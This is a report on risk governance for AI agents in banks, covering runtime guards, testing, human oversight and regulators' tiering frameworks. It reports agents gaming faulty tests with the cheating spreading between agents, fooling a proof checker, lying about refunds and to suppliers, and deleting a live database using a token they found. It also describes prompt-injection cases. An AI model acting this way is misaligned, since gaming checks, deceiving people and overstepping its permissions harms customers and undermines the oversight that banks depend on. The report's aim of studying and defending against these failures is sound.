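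Several participants wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems, but most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The summary doesn't name firms or count opinions, so it doesn't show how many shared the complaint. The Bank of England intends to repeat the roundtables in 2026, according to *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor*.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar concerns from a February meeting of firms and academics. Members said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained", and one thought firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time.

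*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, April 2026) proposes that a bank test each capability its agents have, reuse the results wherever an agent uses that capability, and have software check every step as the agent runs. Two of the paper's four authors, Lukasz Szpruch and Tanveer Bhatti, belong to the consortium, so the consortium's minutes are not independent support for the proposal.

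### Breaking a refund into capabilities

Szpruch and colleagues define a capability as an AI component that carries out a clearly specified, bounded set of actions. Its specification states its authority (which tools it may use, and on what), its constraints, and the evidence needed to validate and monitor it. Their most detailed example is an agent that drafts credit memos, but a bank could divide a fee refund in the same way:

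| Capability | Authority | Constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fee | Read the logged-in customer's account | No other customer's records | How often it finds the right fee in tests |
| Check the policy | Read the refund policy and past refunds | Current policy only | Agreement with answers staff worked out beforehand |
| Pay the refund | Pay up to £25 into the account on file | Never refund the same fee twice | Whether the software blocks every forbidden payment in tests |
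| Write to the customer | Send a message to the address on file | Only after the payment system replies | Whether messages match the log |

Other workflows can use the same capabilities. An agent that handles card disputes also has to find a transaction on a customer's account, so the bank can pool the test results. Suppose the bank tests this capability 1,000 times in each of three workflows and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, each set alone rules out an error rate above about 0.3%, and the 3,000 tests together rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

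The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same in all three workflows. But disputes may be harder, because customers often make several similar payments to the same shop. If the capability made three errors in 1,000 disputes and none elsewhere, the pooled error rate would be 0.1%, while the rate for disputes would be 0.3%. Huyut's experiment is another reason for caution, because one model's accuracy depended heavily on the software around it. A bank should keep separate results for each workflow and pool them only if they look similar.

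Under the proposal, a new workflow inherits the tests, thresholds and controls of the capabilities it reuses. The bank reviews the workflow further only where it involves more autonomy, stronger permissions, worse consequences, greater exposure to outsiders, or errors that are harder to reverse. For example, raising the refund limit from £25 to £250 would make the consequences worse, and accepting requests through a public web form would increase exposure.

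This could save a lot of repeated work, but only if someone notices the change. At PocketOS, nobody would have reported a token saved in a file as a new workflow.

The same five factors determine a workflow's tier, with permissions and consequences counting most. An agent that only drafts refund decisions for an employee would be in Tier 1, where people review consequential steps. One that makes small, reversible payments inside the bank could be in Tier 2, with approved tools and narrow permissions. Szpruch and colleagues give external communications as an example of Tier 3, so an agent that also writes to customers would probably belong there even if it never refunds more than £12. Tier 4 is for agents that can commit the bank to significant, possibly irreversible actions, such as large transfers to other banks. In this tier, software blocks everything the bank has not explicitly permitted.

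### Checking each step as the agent runs

In the proposal, the language model can reason within a capability but can't choose its own permissions or the order of the workflow. Separate software tracks the current state, s, and which actions are possible from it. The function δ(s, a) = s′ means that action a moves the workflow from state s to state s′. If the function has no entry for an action in the current state, the agent can't take that action.

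For a refund that the policy allows, the states might be:

| State | What the software has confirmed | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | The customer has logged in | Find the fee |
| s₁ | The fee is on this customer's account | Check the policy |
| s₂ | The policy allows this refund | Pay the refund |
| s₃ | The payment system has accepted the refund | Write to the customer |
| s₄ | The message matches the log and has gone out | None |

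The agent can't pay from s₀ or s₁, however high the model's confidence that the customer deserves the money. In the credit memo example, a retrieved document falsely states that the credit committee has approved the memo's release. An agent that only has written instructions might treat that statement as true. In the proposed design, an approval counts only if the system has an authenticated record of it, so a customer's claim that a manager has already agreed to a £250 refund would not count either.

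Before each action, the software also applies a guard, a function f(s, Θ) that returns 1 to allow the action or 0 to block it. Θ stands for the limits the bank has set. A payment guard could return 1 only if the fee is on the account, nobody has refunded it, and the refund is at most £25. This guard would allow a first refund of a £12 fee. If the confirmation got lost and the agent tried to pay again, the guard would block the second payment, provided it reads the payment system's own records.

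Guards work well for facts that software can look up, but they can't determine whether a customer had a good reason for paying late. Szpruch and colleagues accept this limit and say that if a bank can't turn a control into a guard, it should treat the control as non-binding and account for the remaining risk. They also reject using another language model as the main check, because it may approve a plausible but wrong answer. For a policy that depends on judging a customer's reasons, the bank would have to write narrower rules or leave the decision to staff.

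According to the proposal, its design "eliminates entire classes of failures". That claim is fair for forbidden actions, as long as every action has to pass through the software. But the design doesn't prevent bad choices among permitted actions, because planted text could still lead the model to refuse a valid request or refund the wrong fee.

#### Logs, drift and containment

The software logs every action with the permission behind it, the guard's decision and any approval. It also logs blocked attempts. Twenty blocked refunds above £25 in one afternoon cost the bank nothing, but they suggest that an attacker is probing the agent or that the agent has started to misread the policy.

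It also checks permissions at every step, not just when the agent logs in. If staff freeze a customer's account halfway through a conversation, the agent can no longer pay a refund into it.

An agent's behaviour can also change gradually without breaking any rule. Suppose a refund agent receives 2,000 requests a week and usually refers 160 of them (8%) to staff. One week it refers only 60. If the referral rate were still 8% and requests were independent, the standard deviation would be about 12, so a drop of 100 is far too large to be due to chance. Customers may be sending simpler requests, or the agent may have stopped recognising difficult ones. Staff can find out which by reading a sample of the cases the agent handled alone.

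When something goes wrong, the bank can restrict the agent without switching it off. It could block payments and let the agent keep finding fees and preparing cases for employees. This partly addresses a concern that some members of the Bank of England consortium raised, that a kill switch might stop a system other services depend on.

Employees still decide the cases the agent can't. The proposal separates these cases into two groups. If the agent found a possible answer but couldn't confirm it, an employee can start from that answer. If the agent used up its permitted steps without finding one, the employee may have to investigate from the beginning.

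Singapore's financial regulator published a similar framework in July. It covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each action before the agent carries it out, and which records the firm keeps, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). The framework is not regulatory guidance.

### The evidence so far

Szpruch and colleagues illustrate their proposal but don't test it. They work through the credit memo workflow and show how two others, reviewing customers' identity documents and reviewing validation reports, could use some of the same capabilities. They don't report error rates or hours saved. An online companion, *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, is presented as a demonstration for educational purposes.

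The authors thank model risk and AI governance staff at eight banks, including HSBC, US Bank and Commerzbank, for reviewing earlier versions. Their reviews make the proposal more likely to fit how banks work, but they don't show that any of the eight banks uses or endorses it.

A bank could test the proposal's central claim with fairly little work. It could pool the results for one capability from four workflows, use them to predict the error rate in a fifth, and then measure the actual rate. If such predictions were usually close, inheriting evidence would be reasonable. If they were often wrong, the bank would have to test each workflow separately and would lose the proposal's main saving.

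The proposal may also weaken effective challenge. The independent risk team would approve how the bank uses capabilities and set the standards for them. The paper warns that if those standards become too prescriptive, the team could end up designing the systems it is supposed to criticise.

### When safe parts are unsafe together

Inheriting evidence works best if capabilities that are safe separately remain safe in combination. Szpruch and colleagues require tests of the combined workflow and list interactions between capabilities among the main remaining risks. But a bank that wants to save time will be tempted to keep those tests short.

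*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may still reach it together. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which together make the third possible. Suppose one agent at a bank can change the account that receives a customer's refunds, and another can pay refunds into the account on file. Neither agent can send money to a stranger by itself. But if an attacker tricks the first agent into changing the account to the attacker's, the second will pay the attacker while following its own rules.

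The result is simple, and banks have long separated duties among staff for the same reason. It shows that testing either agent alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem. The bank could add a guard that blocks refunds to an account that changed in the previous 14 days, but only if someone thinks of the combination. With 30 capabilities, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. The guard also needs information from outside the refund workflow, because the account may have changed days earlier in a separate conversation with the other agent.

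It is harder to say how often such combinations are dangerous in practice. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) reports that 42.6% of 900 agent runs from two public benchmarks included a step that depended on two or more capabilities together. Most of these steps are probably harmless. Paying a refund properly, for example, requires both finding the fee and checking the policy.

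Spera, who works for a company that sells AI for customer service, also gives an example from a telecoms firm. In it, a billing agent and a payment agent, each supposedly safe on its own, can together export customers' data in bulk. The paper's general proof doesn't depend on this example, which fails under the paper's own rules. Those rules already let the billing agent read payment details and therefore export the data without the payment agent.

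### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can also affect each other's behaviour without combining their permissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a dishonest one could make its code return the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, in which software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests.

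Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

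Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model and had the same rule against cheating. A validator who tested the model alone would have had no reason to expect this difference.

Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them, or 34%, still cheated. In another experiment, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents were much more effective before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was recorded as accepted.

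Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

#### How far this applies to customer service

Every task in these experiments was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. A refund agent can usually do its job honestly, by either paying the refund or refusing it. The results therefore don't provide an error rate for customer service.

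The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's Claude Code 200 times. No run copied or removed the cheat. This is consistent with Vaid's result for Claude, but it is weak evidence about the models that did cheat.

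Agents can also discover and spread a cheat that no researcher planted. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical problems, and one found a way to fool the program that checked their proofs. Others learned the trick from a shared library of accepted proofs and from private messages. Some agents checked suspicious proofs, complained and suggested fixes.

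Something similar could happen at a bank that requires a receipt for certain refunds but whose software checks only that the receipt field isn't empty. An agent that can't find the receipt might write "seen", and the system would mark the case as resolved. If other agents consult resolved cases to decide what to do, they could learn to write "seen" too. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a weak automatic check and a shared record of what passed it are the conditions that encouraged cheating in Vaid's experiments.

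Cheating did not spread easily without a shared record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, and 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. A bank that starts a new conversation for each customer therefore has some protection, as long as its agents don't learn from unchecked cases. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For refunds, that could mean showing agents only cases that an employee has compared with the original documents.

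Anthropic ran an experiment closer to customer service, in a small real shop. Claudius, the agent running the shop, had been giving too many discounts, so Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. The experiment covered a single shop, but a validator who measured only discounts would have judged the second agent a success.

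### Testing again when the model changes

Under the proposal, a bank repeats the relevant tests when the model, a tool, the instructions or the agent's memory changes. It also repeats them after an incident or signs of drift, or when an agent gains authority. Members of the Bank of England consortium said firms may have little control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice.

A newer model may be worse at the task that matters to the bank. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic uses, including in its resistance to prompt injection, although safeguards closed the gap in practice.

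Behaviour can also improve in one version and deteriorate in the next. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, has successive models run a simulated vending machine business. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 lied about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 did not. Deceptive negotiating then returned in Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later earned a record profit while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. These agents were competing for profit in a simulation, so a bank's agent may behave better, but the bank can't assume that an update will preserve good behaviour.

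Updating the language model is more disruptive when capabilities are shared. If they all use the same model, a new version puts all their pooled evidence in doubt at once. Tests of the £25 limit remain valid because ordinary software enforces it. The bank can therefore start by retesting the capabilities that depend most on the model's judgement, such as checking the policy.

The bank should run the old and new versions of the agent on the same past requests and compare the results case by case. Suppose each version gets 30 of 1,000 requests wrong. The overall error rate is unchanged, but if only ten of those errors are the same, the new version fails on 20 requests that the old one handled correctly. If most of those 20 involve joint accounts, the bank has found a new weakness that the overall error rate did not show.

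It also needs to test agents together. In Vaid's experiments, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17% when the record contained no accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, the rates rose to 86% and 58%. A bank that compared the two only on honest records would have chosen GPT-4.1, the model more influenced by an earlier cheat.

These tests take time, so a bank should ask the vendor to keep the old version available until they are complete. If the vendor refuses, the bank can have the agent draft refunds for employees to approve until the new version passes.

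## The OCC's November 2026 framework and its four tiers

Szpruch and colleagues proposed their tiers from outside government. On November 4, 2026, the OCC published its own four tiers for its bank examiners, in a framework accompanying its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC numbers its tiers in the opposite order, with Tier 1 the most dangerous and Tier 4 the least.

The framework's title uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, not machines that are cleverer than people. US federal agencies began using the new term after an executive order this autumn. The OCC adds the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" to the older legal definition, but this doesn't clarify what the term covers. The agency used AI to help prepare the framework and says that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

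The framework fills part of the gap that SR 26-2 left by excluding generative and agentic AI. But the OCC issued it alone, and according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), it covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State regulators are the main supervisors of many other US banks, and their national association released its own AI framework in September.

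### A resource for examiners

Examiners may use the framework to decide what to ask about a bank's AI. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework for "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A refund agent that pays the wrong customer creates an operational problem for the bank, and one that misstates a fee creates a compliance problem. Banks already have staff and limits for both. They do not need a separate "risk appetite" (a statement of how much risk the board will accept) for AI.

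The framework makes public much of what examiners had been asking in private. CNA reports that in June, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, who had the authority to step in, and how a bank would leave a vendor after a security breach.

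By October, examiners were asking more specific questions about agents. According to Khaleej Times, they asked what would stop an agent from exceeding its authority and whether people were still involved in key decisions. They also asked whether banks used Chinese-developed models, and whether they used agents to defend against cyberattacks. They questioned large, mid-size and smaller banks. Both reports cite unnamed sources, who said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

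The November framework again covers limits, approval, records and shutdown, so a bank that has not been examined this year can now prepare for questions about them too.

### What determines a system's rating

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

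A program that is easy to understand can still be far more dangerous than a language model if nobody has checked it. Suppose a bank has a short program that refunds a fee whenever a customer ticks "charged twice". A mistake in that program would pay out money immediately. If the bank also uses a language model to draft credit memos, the model's draft might contain a made-up figure, but an employee reads it before anyone lends.

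This principle would have given Michigan's fraud system a high rating, although it ran on fixed rules. An examiner today may not apply the framework to such a system, however. The OCC says the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, and SR 26-2 excludes most fixed rules, so a program that nobody calls an agent could be covered by neither document.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists nine factors a bank may consider when assessing a use of AI. The questions in the table apply these factors to a refund agent.

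| Factor | A question about a refund agent |
|---|---|
| Decision consequence | Does it decide on refunds or only suggest them? |
| Reversibility | Can the bank recover a wrong payment, and how soon? |
| Customer and financial impact | How much could a customer or the bank lose? |
| Autonomy | Which refunds does it pay without approval? |
| Permission scope | What else do its credentials let it read or change? |
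| Data sensitivity | Does it see only the fee or the customer's whole payment history? |
| Explainability | Can staff trace why it refused a request? |
| Provenance | Who built the model, and who can change it? |
| Interdependencies | Which other systems rely on what it does? |

Explainability matters most where the law requires reasons. A US lender that rejects an applicant generally has to send an "adverse action notice" with the main reasons. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the OCC tests whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for duties like this one. An explanation the agent writes afterwards would be weak evidence, for the same reason as the PocketOS agent's "confession". The lender needs a record of the facts and the rule behind the decision, made at the time of the decision.

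Provenance can be hard to establish because a vendor may build its product on another company's model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a bank may then depend on a company with which it has no contract. The bank stays accountable for the result. A vendor can also add AI features to software the bank has used for years, and the bank may not think to rate it again.

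The OCC uses a shorter list of factors to assign tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives seven, which don't include permission scope or interdependencies. This omission is a weakness for agents, because an agent with a harmless task can still have dangerous permissions, as at PocketOS. Examiners who used only the tiering method could miss such permissions, though they would ask about them if they read the whole framework.

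### The four tiers

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the OCC's profile and examples for each tier. The table gives both in plainer words.

| Tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data, no direct action, full human control | Office productivity tools, general coding help, answers to staff questions |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with limited sensitive data and reversible results | Summaries of documents for credit memos, research help |
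| 2: High | Acts directly while a person monitors it, or carries great weight in a decision, with moderate to high impact | Help with loan underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, code that changes internal systems or access to data |
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and with some or full autonomy, with high impact and little or no chance of reversal | Autonomous payments, instant credit decisions, release of transactions held for suspected fraud, access to financial markets |

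The main difference between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is whether a person must approve the result before it takes effect. Removing that approval step can raise a system's tier even if its software stays the same.

Coding assistants fall in Tier 4 (low risk) when they give general help with code, and in Tier 2 (high risk) when they help with code that changes internal systems or access to data. Crowell & Moring concludes that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, not by its label. The PocketOS agent would have been in Tier 4 by its label, but with the token it found, it fitted Tier 1 much better.

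Messages to customers are in Tier 2 even when no money moves. That is reasonable after cases like Air Canada's, and the OCC mentions invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. But this puts a reminder about opening hours in the same tier as a promise to waive interest, so a bank would still need to separate messages by what customers might do in response.

The refund agent that pays up to $25 without approval fits none of the four profiles. It acts directly, which rules out Tiers 3 and 4. "Autonomous payments" is an example of Tier 1, but a wrong $25 refund has little impact and the bank can often reverse it. Tier 2 is about as serious as this case, but its profile includes human monitoring.

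An examiner could reasonably choose Tier 2 if the payment system enforces the $25 limit and staff monitor the payments. If the agent's credentials allow refunds of any size from any account, Tier 1 is the better choice. Restricting those credentials would lower the tier more reliably than improving the model's accuracy.

### Six pillars, from purpose to assurance

The OCC groups 16 areas of control into six pillars. *Purpose* is what a system may do, and *risk* is what could happen if its output or action is wrong. *Control* covers the safeguards against forbidden or unsafe actions. *Oversight* concerns who monitors the system and who answers for it. *Resilience* is the bank's ability to contain a failure and recover while its important services keep running, and *assurance* is the evidence that the controls still work.

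The OCC suggests that a bank describe a system's purpose in testable terms. An example is "Pays refunds of up to $25 to the logged-in customer, refers hardship cases to staff and never changes an address." A tester can ask the agent to change an address and see whether it does. "Helps customers with fees" is too vague to test this way. A bank may also record which actions the agent can take alone, which need approval, and when it should decline to act.

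An action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the refund agent notices an out-of-date address and corrects it. The customer benefits, but the correction shows that the agent can change addresses, and a misread message or an attacker might cause the next change. If the bank judged the agent only by its results, it would not discover this problem until someone was harmed.

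Mayer Brown recommends writing these limits into contracts with vendors. Its example is a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims. The contract could also require the vendor to report any action outside those limits, even if it causes no harm.

#### When a person's approval counts

A Tier 3 rating depends on somebody approving the system's work. If employees approve everything without looking, the system is in effect acting alone, and its true tier is higher than its recorded one. Crowell & Moring quotes the OCC's warning against reducing a person's role to "a nominal click".

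According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate an action and then reject, change or stop it. Michigan's fraud examiners often lacked both the right information and the authority to depart from the system's rules.

Capacity is the easiest to check. An employee who has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If it takes four minutes to read the request, open the account and check the policy, one person can properly review only 120 a day, and the bank needs four people. A bank that cannot afford four reviewers would do better to limit the agent's permissions than to rely on one reviewer.

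An employee who monitors an agent without approving each action needs enough time to intervene. If an agent pays a $25 refund every 20 seconds and an employee takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, another 15 refunds go out, which a bank can probably tolerate. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so only a limit or delay already in place would have helped.

Crowell & Moring suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight works. But these records can be ambiguous. If an employee approved 12,000 refunds and rejected none, the agent may be excellent or the employee may not be reading the refunds. The bank can find out by planting refunds it knows to be wrong. If reviewers catch six of 20 planted errors, or 30%, and the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong, about 2.1% are still wrong after review (3% × 0.7). An estimate from only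 20 planted errors is rough, but it is much better than assuming reviewers catch everything.

Passing this test once may not be enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it, and that users have nearly all the responsibility for checking agents' work but almost none of the tools to do it well. They want developers and employers to support reviewers' judgement and counteract the loss of skill. Their article is a position paper that draws on wider research into automation, so it does not show how quickly bank employees would lose these skills. Still, a bank could guard against the problem cheaply by repeating the planted-error test every few months and having reviewers decide some cases before they see the agent's answer.

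#### What limits an agent

Greenberg Traurig lists controls for agents, including least privilege, rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when some measure crosses a threshold, while a kill switch lets a person stop it.

An agent that pays 2,000 refunds a week averages about 12 an hour. Suppose a faulty update makes it start paying old requests again at 6 p.m., at a rate of six a minute. A circuit breaker that trips at 60 refunds an hour would stop the agent after ten minutes, and the bank would lose at most $1,500. Without a circuit breaker or a daily limit, the agent could make 5,040 payments before staff arrive at 8 a.m., and the bank could lose up to $126,000.

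That circuit breaker would miss an agent that pays the normal number of refunds to the wrong people. To catch this, the bank's software has to compare each payment with the record of fees. Several limits that detect different mistakes therefore protect the bank better than one very strict limit.

A kill switch also needs a plan for how the agent's work will get done once it is off. If the employees who used to handle refunds have left or forgotten how, switching off the agent leaves customers with nobody to help them. Managers who know this may hesitate to use the switch, and a tested fallback makes it easier for them to act early.

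The OCC treats customers' own agents separately from those a bank's vendors supply. Crowell & Moring advises banks to decide how they will identify customers' agents, establish what each may do, cap its transactions and revoke its access. The firm is more cautious than Tang about who pays for mistakes. It thinks giving an agent access does not by itself settle whether a disputed transfer was authorised, because the customer's instructions, the method of access and the company running the agent also matter.

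#### Running normally while acting wrongly

An AI agent can do more damage when it keeps working than when it stops, a failure banks have long prepared for. National Law Review reports that the OCC recognises that an AI system may take harmful actions while operating normally from a technical standpoint.

Routine technical monitoring checks whether a system is available, how fast it responds and whether it reports errors. Suppose a bank's agent tells customers that the overdraft fee is $10 when it is $35. The agent answers every message within two seconds and never crashes, so all three measures look excellent. Security staff would not notice either, because nobody has broken in. Another National Law Review article lists disclosed customer data, altered account records and unauthorised transactions among the harms an agent can cause without a conventional breach or outage.

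To find such errors, a bank has to check what the agent said and did, not just whether it was running. Morrison Foerster says that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The rare events need their own alarms, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time performs well on average but could still send one customer's statement to another.

Correcting the agent is only the first part of the repair. If it misquotes the overdraft fee to 300 customers a day for three weeks, 6,300 people are told the wrong fee. Legal 500 describes three steps a bank may take after such a failure: identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

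The second step can take the most effort. Many of the 6,300 customers will never have overdrawn their accounts. Some will have paid one fee that was $25 higher than they expected, and others five, for a total of $125. A flat payment of $25 to everybody would be quick, but it would compensate people who lost nothing and leave others $100 short. To work out what each customer lost, the bank needs the agent's messages, their dates and each customer's later fees.

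### How the UK, Canada and Singapore grade such systems

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its approach in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23). The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks rate models by materiality and complexity, and for AI the complexity rating can reflect how hard the model is to explain. A sophisticated drafting tool could therefore score higher on complexity than a simple payment rule, but might score lower on materiality.

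SS1/23 is better than SR 26-2 on fixed rules. It asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to decision rules that are not models, if those rules are complex and have a material effect on business decisions. A bank could use this to bring an automated refund policy under proper testing. But it could still leave out a system as simple as Michigan's averaging of wages, on the grounds that the system is not complex.

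Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks. Its broad definition of a model, which CRA contrasted with the US one, explicitly includes AI. Institutions rate each model using both quantitative measures, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, and judgements about factors such as its autonomy and impact on customers. A refund agent would therefore go into the inventory, and its autonomy could raise its rating even if its payments were small.

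In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would rate their uses of AI by impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance is close to what the OCC means by autonomy, because a firm relies more on a system when fewer people check its work. The authority's July framework for agents adds controls on each action an agent takes as it runs. A separate Singapore framework for agents in any industry includes reversibility, as the OCC's does.

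All of these authorities expect more control where an error would do more harm. They differ mainly on how much weight to give a system's complexity. An international bank can reconcile their approaches by recording a system's complexity separately from the consequences of an error.

### Should the OCC have set a scoring rule?

The OCC does not say how to combine its seven tiering factors, and Greenberg Traurig notes that it assigns no fixed controls to each tier. Rating each factor as low, medium or high would give 2,187 possible combinations, but the OCC describes only four profiles. Two examiners could put the same refund agent in different tiers, and both could defend their choice. Banks also have a reason to prefer the lower tier, because strict controls cost money.

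A formula would make ratings more consistent, but it could misrate the same kinds of system every time. Suppose the OCC averaged seven ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high). An autonomous agent that sends large, irreversible payments might get 3 for consequence, reversibility, impact and autonomy, and 1 for the other three factors because it is a simple program, written by the bank, that sees little sensitive data. A research assistant that cannot act might get 3 for data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, 2 for consequence and impact, and 1 for reversibility and autonomy. Both average 2.1, so the formula would treat them alike, although only the payment agent could empty an account overnight.

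Other formulas would avoid that mistake, but any published threshold gives banks a reason to design systems that fall just below it. Relying on judgement is therefore defensible. The OCC could still make its judgement more predictable by publishing a dozen borderline cases and explaining which tier it would choose for each. The agency calls the framework a "living document" and expects to update it regularly, so it could add these cases without writing a rule.

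A bank can also depart from the framework without breaking any law. The best argument for leaving it non-binding is that the technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. CNA's sources worried in June that formal guidance could quickly become outdated. Binding rules could also turn into a checklist, with banks documenting the same 16 components for a harmless office tool as for an agent with too much access, and giving the agent no more attention.

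This argument is stronger for details, such as how to test an agent, because that advice may be out of date in a year. It is weaker for the basics, because a bank will still need to know which agents it runs, what they can access and who can stop them. The OCC could have made those basics a firm expectation and left the rest open.

Existing law fills some of the gap. Using AI does not change a bank's duties on lending, payments or honest communication, and examiners can act when a bank breaches them. Their strongest routine tool short of formal enforcement is a "matter requiring attention", a written demand that the bank fix a problem. Under standards that the OCC and the FDIC have applied since November 2, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law, not a possible future one, or for an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial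 risk, according to Crowell & Moring.

Before anyone is harmed, an examiner might find that a refund agent's credentials give it access to every customer's account. If the agent could also pay out millions of dollars, the examiner may be able to show a material financial risk to the bank and demand a change. That risk would be harder to show if the agent could only read the records, because much of the harm from a leak would fall on customers rather than the bank.

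## Classifying acting systems in a risk inventory

The systems behind the incidents ranged from if-then rules to a leading language model. The table compares what each system did, what allowed it to do so and who paid.

| Case | Action | What the permissions allowed | Could anyone undo it? | Time to detection | Human review beforehand | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud findings | Accused people of fraud and took their money | Making findings, setting penalties, starting collection | Partly, with refunds that often came years later | 22 months until the agency stopped it | None in the computer-only cases | Claimants, then the state |
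| Air Canada's chatbot | Gave a wrong refund rule | Answering customers on the airline's website | No, the customer had already flown | About 12 weeks | None | The customer, then the airline |
| Cursor's support emails | Invented a login policy | Emailing customers for the company | Partly, but some users said they had cancelled | Hours | None reported | Users and the company |
| Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw | Could send customer data to a stranger | Reading records and contacting a trusted web address | No, once data had left | Researchers found it first | An employee asked a question but approved nothing | Nobody, as far as is known |
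| PocketOS | Deleted the live database | Deleting storage, with a token the agent found | Yes, by the following Monday | Minutes, by the founder's account | None | Car-rental firms and PocketOS |
| Customers' own agents at banks | Reportedly phoned in a complaint unasked | Nearly everything the customer could do online | Depends on the action | Unknown | Unknown | No established loss |

PocketOS's founder knew about the deletion almost at once, but its customers still had no bookings on Saturday morning. In Michigan, slow detection made the errors far worse because the system kept making them. An inventory therefore needs to record both how soon a firm would notice an error and whether it could still do anything about it by then.

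The people harmed first were usually outside the organisation that ran the system. The US definition of model risk makes it easy for a bank to count only its own losses, but a bank that did so would rate the risk of most of these systems too low.

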